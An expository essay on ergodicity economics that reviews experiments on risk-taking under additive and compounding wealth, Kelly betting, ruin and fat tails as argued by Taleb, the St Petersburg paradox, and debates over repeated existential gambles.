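Participants started each session with 1,000 points, and their total stayed on the screen and changed after every choice. They earned an amount proportional to their final points, about $75 on average, plus a fixed fee of the same size. The learning phase no longer had limits on wealth. In each of 160 choices, one gamble contained both the best and the worst of the four possible outcomes. In the multiplicative session, for example, a participant might choose between a gamble that multiplied wealth by 2.164 or 0.427 and another that multiplied it by 1.446 or 0.841. The first has an average return of 30% but shrinks wealth by 4% a round in the long run, while the second has an average return of 14% and grows wealth by 10% a round.

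The group's most likely η was 0.10 under additive dynamics, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.27, and 1.06 under multiplicative dynamics, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.46. Both intervals contain the predicted value, though the second is also consistent with people being noticeably bolder or more cautious than the logarithm implies. All 58 participants had a higher estimate in the multiplicative session, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group's. Estimates made separately for each person vary more widely but show the same shift.

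People who were more cautious than others under additive dynamics also tended to be more cautious under multiplicative dynamics (correlation 0.44). Skjold and colleagues accept that temperament matters alongside dynamics, a more modest claim than Peters's remark about people and their circumstances. Differences in luck or in the variability of wealth did not explain the shift in caution between the two dynamics.

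These results make delayed payment and hidden wealth unlikely explanations. Ambiguity is harder to rule out. Participants picked the better of two images equally well in both sessions, but this only required them to know how the images ranked. They could still have been less sure about the size of the multiplicative effects. The experiments were also limited because the experimenters steered wealth away from extremes during the choices and nobody could lose their own money.

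The version of expected utility theory that did so badly was narrow. In what Skjold and colleagues call the "EUT model", each person has one value of η and applies it to the current number of points in each choice. They acknowledge that this is a specific interpretation of the theory. A person with logarithmic utility for the final payment would also have violated the model, but should become more cautious towards the end of the additive session, as the remaining rounds offer less prospect of further gains. Skjold and colleagues found the shift in η between sessions in both the first and the second half of the choices, which counts somewhat against this alternative, though they did not set out to test it.

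Many economists would not be surprised if a fixed utility function failed. Doctor and colleagues note that experiments have shown violations of expected utility theory for decades, and that many economists prefer prospect theory, a psychological alternative in which people judge gains and losses separately and misweigh probabilities. Meder and colleagues found that growth maximisation predicted choices better than prospect theory. But their version of prospect theory left out the misweighing of probabilities, which can matter even for a fair coin, because a pessimist may give the better outcome less than half the weight.

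### Time pressure and a biased coin

In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues showed 81 people bets as numbers instead of images. In 70 of the 80 choices, the two bets had equal expected values but different spreads. Under additive dynamics these bets also had equal growth rates, while under multiplicative dynamics the safer one always grew faster. Some participants saw a running clock, which put them under mild pressure without imposing a deadline. The clock made no difference to choices in the additive game, but in the multiplicative game participants who saw it chose the safer bet more often.

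Vanhoyweghen and colleagues take this as a sign that intuition favours growth. It also means that people who felt free to think were less likely to choose the growth-maximising bet. This may be partly because the participants had learned about expected values, which were equal for the two bets. The prizes may also have contributed, since only the six people with the highest final capital won anything, and a risky bet can be a sensible choice in a contest like that.

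Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey let people choose their own stakes in repeated even-money bets on a coin that came up heads 60% of the time. Kelly's private-wire example has the same odds, so his formula again gives a stake of 20%. The average stake was about 15%, according to Skjold and colleagues, but stakes varied widely, both between people and from bet to bet. Staking 15% every time would achieve 94% of the maximum growth rate, while alternating between nothing and 30%, which gives the same average stake, would achieve only 37%. An average near Kelly's fraction is therefore weak evidence that people followed anything like Kelly's rule. Haghani and Dewey also had no additive game for comparison, so their results cannot show whether people adapt to the dynamics.

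### From what people do to what they should do

The Copenhagen experiments are good evidence that people without quantitative training can become more cautious within a single session when gains and losses compound. This does not show that growth maximisation is the right policy, because people's behaviour can be mistaken. They make systematic errors about compounding, such as underestimating how fast it works. Likewise, if all the participants had followed expected value and gone broke, Peters could still have said that they should have done otherwise.

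Meder and colleagues limit their conclusions to the money in the game. For a participant with savings and decades of earnings ahead, a session worth about $75 was a small bet. The growth criterion, applied to everything that participant owned, would therefore have implied almost linear choices in both sessions, as long as the payment was well below its upper limit. The participants who came closest to the predicted η of 1 maximised the growth of their points but somewhat reduced the money they could expect to take home.

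## Ruin, fat tails and bets made once

A player who falls to zero in the additive game can win the money back if someone lends them a stake, because the next heads still adds 50 cents. Under multiplicative dynamics, a player at zero stays there, because any factor times zero is zero. Peters and Gell-Mann call zero wealth an absorbing state, which a process can reach but never leave. The compounding coin never reduces a player's wealth to exactly zero, but many real risks can.

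A small chance of ruin in each round becomes a large one over many rounds. If the chance is 1% per round, the share of players still in the game after T rounds is 0.99 to the power T, which is 90% after 10 rounds, 37% after 100 and 0.7% after 500.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a delivery robot. A direct route through a crowd earns 90 points a trip, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A slower, safe route earns 80. The direct route has the higher average per trip, about 89 points. But a robot that always takes it earns only 8,910 points on average before it is destroyed, and a robot on the safe route passes that total after 112 trips. Expected value also favours the safe route when calculated over a long enough sequence of trips rather than per trip.

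### Taleb's argument

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, bases his case against conventional cost-benefit analysis on ruin. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) he credits Peters and Gell-Mann with having "revolutionized decision theory". He imagines 100 people visiting a casino. If the 28th gambler loses everything, the 29th can still play, so the average result of all 100 is a good guide to the casino's edge. But a person who gambles every day and loses everything on day 28 can't play on day 29, so the average across people misleads someone who has to survive the whole sequence.

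Taleb concludes that nobody can judge a risk of ruin in isolation. A person who rides a motorcycle, smokes, flies their own propeller plane and joins the mafia will almost certainly die early, even if each risk looks tolerable alone. He also criticises psychologists who call people irrational for fearing small risks, because their studies cover a single exposure, while people face such risks repeatedly.

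Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, extend the argument to society. Human extinction would be permanent, so they treat it as an infinite harm. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs every finite benefit. They therefore oppose any action with a genuine risk of global ruin, and want severe limits on genetically modified organisms for this reason. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harms that stay local.

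Ruin is certain in the long run if people keep taking a risk at a constant level, but not if the risk shrinks quickly enough from round to round. For example, if the chance of ruin is 1% in the first round and halves in every later round, the total chance stays below 2%.

Treating ruin as infinitely bad is harder to defend, because almost any policy, including doing nothing, carries some chance of catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived natural variations for three billion years. That is reasonable, but it means the size of the probability matters again. Ford raised a related objection to ergodicity economics on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. He argued that if ruin is a special case beyond ordinary analysis, people should perhaps drop everything and work on preventing asteroid strikes.

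### The logarithm of zero

The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a gamble with any chance of total loss has an expected change in log wealth of minus infinity. The logarithmic criterion therefore rules out any such gamble.

Refusing any bet that risks ruin is often sensible. In *On Time and Risk*, Peters describes a bet on a die. A six wins you 100 times your total wealth, and any other number takes everything you own. The expected return is 1,583%, but five players in six lose everything. Someone with Cramer's square-root utility would accept, because that function gives zero wealth a finite utility, which the possible gain outweighs here.

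But the criterion would also reject the bet if the die had a billion sides and only one of them meant ruin. It also cannot rank a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of ruin against one with a one-in-a-billion chance, since both score minus infinity. That is correct in the limit of infinite time, because a player who repeats either gamble for ever will be ruined. But a player lasts about ten rounds on average with the first gamble and about a billion with the second, and a mortal player cares about that difference. If ruin includes death, every option carries some risk of ruin, so the criterion cannot rank any of them.

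One repair is to assume that wealth never falls below some small positive floor, because a bankrupt person usually has future earnings or family to fall back on. Whether the criterion accepts a gamble then depends on the floor chosen. Suppose a person with $100,000 can gain 10% but might lose everything. With a floor of $1,000, the criterion accepts a chance of ruin of up to 2.0%. With a floor of $1 the limit is 0.8%, and with a floor of one cent it is 0.6%. Ergodicity economics does not specify which floor to use, and there is no floor when the gamble risks death.

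Ignoring very small probabilities also works, as long as the cutoff applies to all of a person's exposures together. Someone who takes 10,000 independent risks, each with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, has a 63% chance of ruin overall, even though each risk looks small enough to ignore. Alternatively, a bettor could minimise the chance of ruin first and use growth only to break ties. This rule ranks every pair of gambles, but a bettor who follows it would give up any amount of growth for the slightest gain in safety.

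Taleb's own measure is the loss of life expectancy from an exposure repeated at its usual frequency. A person with a constant 1% chance of dying each year can expect to live another 100 years, and a hobby that adds a yearly risk of one in 10,000 takes about one year off. This is the most useful of the repairs because it gives finite numbers that people can compare. But people still have to decide how much pleasure or growth a year of life is worth, and the growth criterion was meant to make such preferences unnecessary.

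### The St Petersburg game

Rare outcomes can also be enormous gains. A distribution has fat tails if its rare extremes account for much of its average or its spread. The classic example is the St Petersburg game, which grew out of a puzzle that Nicolas Bernoulli posed in 1713. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The player receives $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. The expected payout is

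½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

which is infinite. By the linear criterion a player should pay any price for a ticket, yet few people would pay more than a few dollars.

For a player with wealth W who pays a price P, the expected change in log wealth is

½ ln[(W − P + 1)/W] + ¼ ln[(W − P + 2)/W] + ⅛ ln[(W − P + 4)/W] + …

This sum is finite because each further toss halves the probability, while doubling the payout eventually adds only a constant amount to the logarithm. The player should pay at most the price at which the sum is zero, which is $5.97 for someone with $1,000 and $10.94 for someone with $1 million. Each doubling of wealth adds about 50 cents to this price. Logarithmic utility gives the same prices.

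The infinite expected payout also depends on prizes that nobody could pay. If the organiser cancels the game after 40 tosses without heads, the top prize is about $550 billion and the expected payout is only $20.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger proposed payouts that grow fast enough to make expected logarithmic utility infinite. In a simplified version from Peters (2011), a first head on toss n pays e^(2^n) dollars. The first five prizes are $7.39, $54.60, $2,981, $8.9 million and $79 trillion. The logarithm of the prize doubles with every toss while the probability halves, so the terms of the expected utility approach 1 and their sum is infinite. Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit, which rules out the logarithm. Samuelson and other leading economists accepted his argument.

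Peters and Gell-Mann answer that Menger forgot the price of the ticket. If the price is so high that heads on the first toss would leave the player with nothing, the first term is minus infinity. A player with $1 million who follows the logarithmic criterion therefore refuses any price of $1,000,007.39 or more. This refutes the claim that such a player would pay any price, however high. But the player would still pay $1,000,007 for a ticket that leaves them with 39 cents half the time. Peters admits that real people would be "ill-advised" to take the criterion literally here, because nobody could play such a game often enough for the time average to matter.

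Peters and Gell-Mann also point out that real amounts of money are finite, which is a better defence. If the organiser stops after four tosses and refunds the ticket when none of them is heads, the top prize is $8.9 million and the millionaire should pay at most about $150,000. With five tosses, the top prize is $79 trillion and the most the millionaire should pay rises to about $555,000.

### When nobody knows the odds

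All these calculations assume the probabilities are known. Suppose a fund gains 5% in a normal year and loses 99.9% in a disaster. Its time-average growth rate is positive only if disasters happen in fewer than 0.7% of years. At exactly that frequency, the fund has about an even chance of getting through a century without a disaster. An investor who sees a hundred good years therefore learns very little about whether the growth rate is positive.

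Taleb reports that a single observation accounts for 94% of the kurtosis, a standard measure of tail fatness, in 46 years of silver prices. He also cites the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose loss at least two partners called a ten-standard-deviation event. The chance of such an event is about one in 10²³ under a bell curve, but one in 203 under the fat-tailed distribution that Taleb uses for comparison. An investor who follows the logarithmic criterion still has to choose the distribution by some other means.

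Taleb recommends limiting exposure instead of trying to estimate tiny probabilities, and the criterion helps here. An investor who keeps half their wealth in cash, and restores that share every year, can still grow richer in the long run if the fund has a disaster in up to 3.4% of years.

Rare extremes also distort reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually to maximise its expected total reward. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained a standard algorithm to choose stakes in the compounding coin game. It learned to stake too much, which they attribute to a few very lucky runs in training. Its median wealth fell from 100 to 0.00025 after 1,000 tosses, but rose to 5,645 when they used changes in log wealth as the reward. They also developed a way to estimate the ergodicity transformation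 from data, though in 2026 Baumann and colleagues reported that researchers had tried this and related methods only in fairly simple environments.

### Bets made once

Peters and Gell-Mann consider most talk of one-off gambles misguided, because any gamble affects what a person can do afterwards. Someone may sell a house only once, but the sale is one of many different risks in a lifetime, and the effects of those risks on wealth compound. The exception they give is a bet on a coin toss after which the player drops dead, and they write that their methods "are not developed for such a-typical cases."

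Extinction fits neither category neatly, since there is a future only if the bet succeeds. Writers on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related site about reasoning, have argued at length over an example from March 2022. The economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. In the conversation, which Taylor Pearson quotes, Bankman-Fried had just agreed that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He was willing to play, provided the two Earths did not interact. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds, there is a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise there are none.

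*Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* defends accepting a similar bet on a fair coin, with a prize worth slightly more than double everything the chooser values. The objection that a second Earth would be worth less than the first doesn't apply, because the prize is defined by its value and would have to be larger. The argument is weakest where it moves from value to risk, because a person can agree that one future is twice as good as another and still refuse to stake everything on a coin flip, unless "twice as good" already means "worth an even chance of losing everything".

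The best argument against accepting is that the reasons for playing once apply equally to the next round, and anyone who keeps playing will destroy everything with probability one. There is never a best time to stop, because playing another round always has a higher expected value than stopping.

This is a problem for risk neutrality, but it does not show that time averages are the solution. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that someone who dislikes the results of maximising expected money over many bets should not do it for a single bet either: "The culprit is the utility function." For someone with square-root utility, the expected utility of one round of Cowen's game is 0.51 × √2, or 72%, of their current utility, so they refuse the first round. Someone using the logarithmic criterion would also refuse, but they would refuse even if the chance of doubling the Earth were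 99.9999%.

The case for risk neutrality is stronger when the stake is a donor's money. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes a podcast in which Bankman-Fried argued for altruistic risk-taking. A tenth million dollars may add little to a rich person's life, but it can save as many lives as the first million if enough people still need help. In an example from *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, a donor has enough money to save one in 1,024 of a town's residents. The donor can also repeatedly bet the whole fund, double or nothing, with a 51% chance of winning each time. Ten wins in a row would save everyone. Trying for them raises each resident's chance of survival from one in 1,024 to one in 840, which gives every resident a reason to want the donor to gamble.

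However, the donor in this example may play as often as they like. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* accepts in a footnote that if the money is infinitely divisible, Kelly betting does far better and saves everyone. At the Kelly stake of 2% of the fund, this would take roughly 35,000 bets. Staking everything makes sense only for a donor who cannot divide the fund or has very few bets left. The essay also notes that most causes have diminishing returns. For example, the second $100 million spent on AI safety research buys much less than the first. A small donor can largely ignore this, because their gains and losses barely change what a cause has to spend, but a donor who supplies most of a cause's money has to take it into account.
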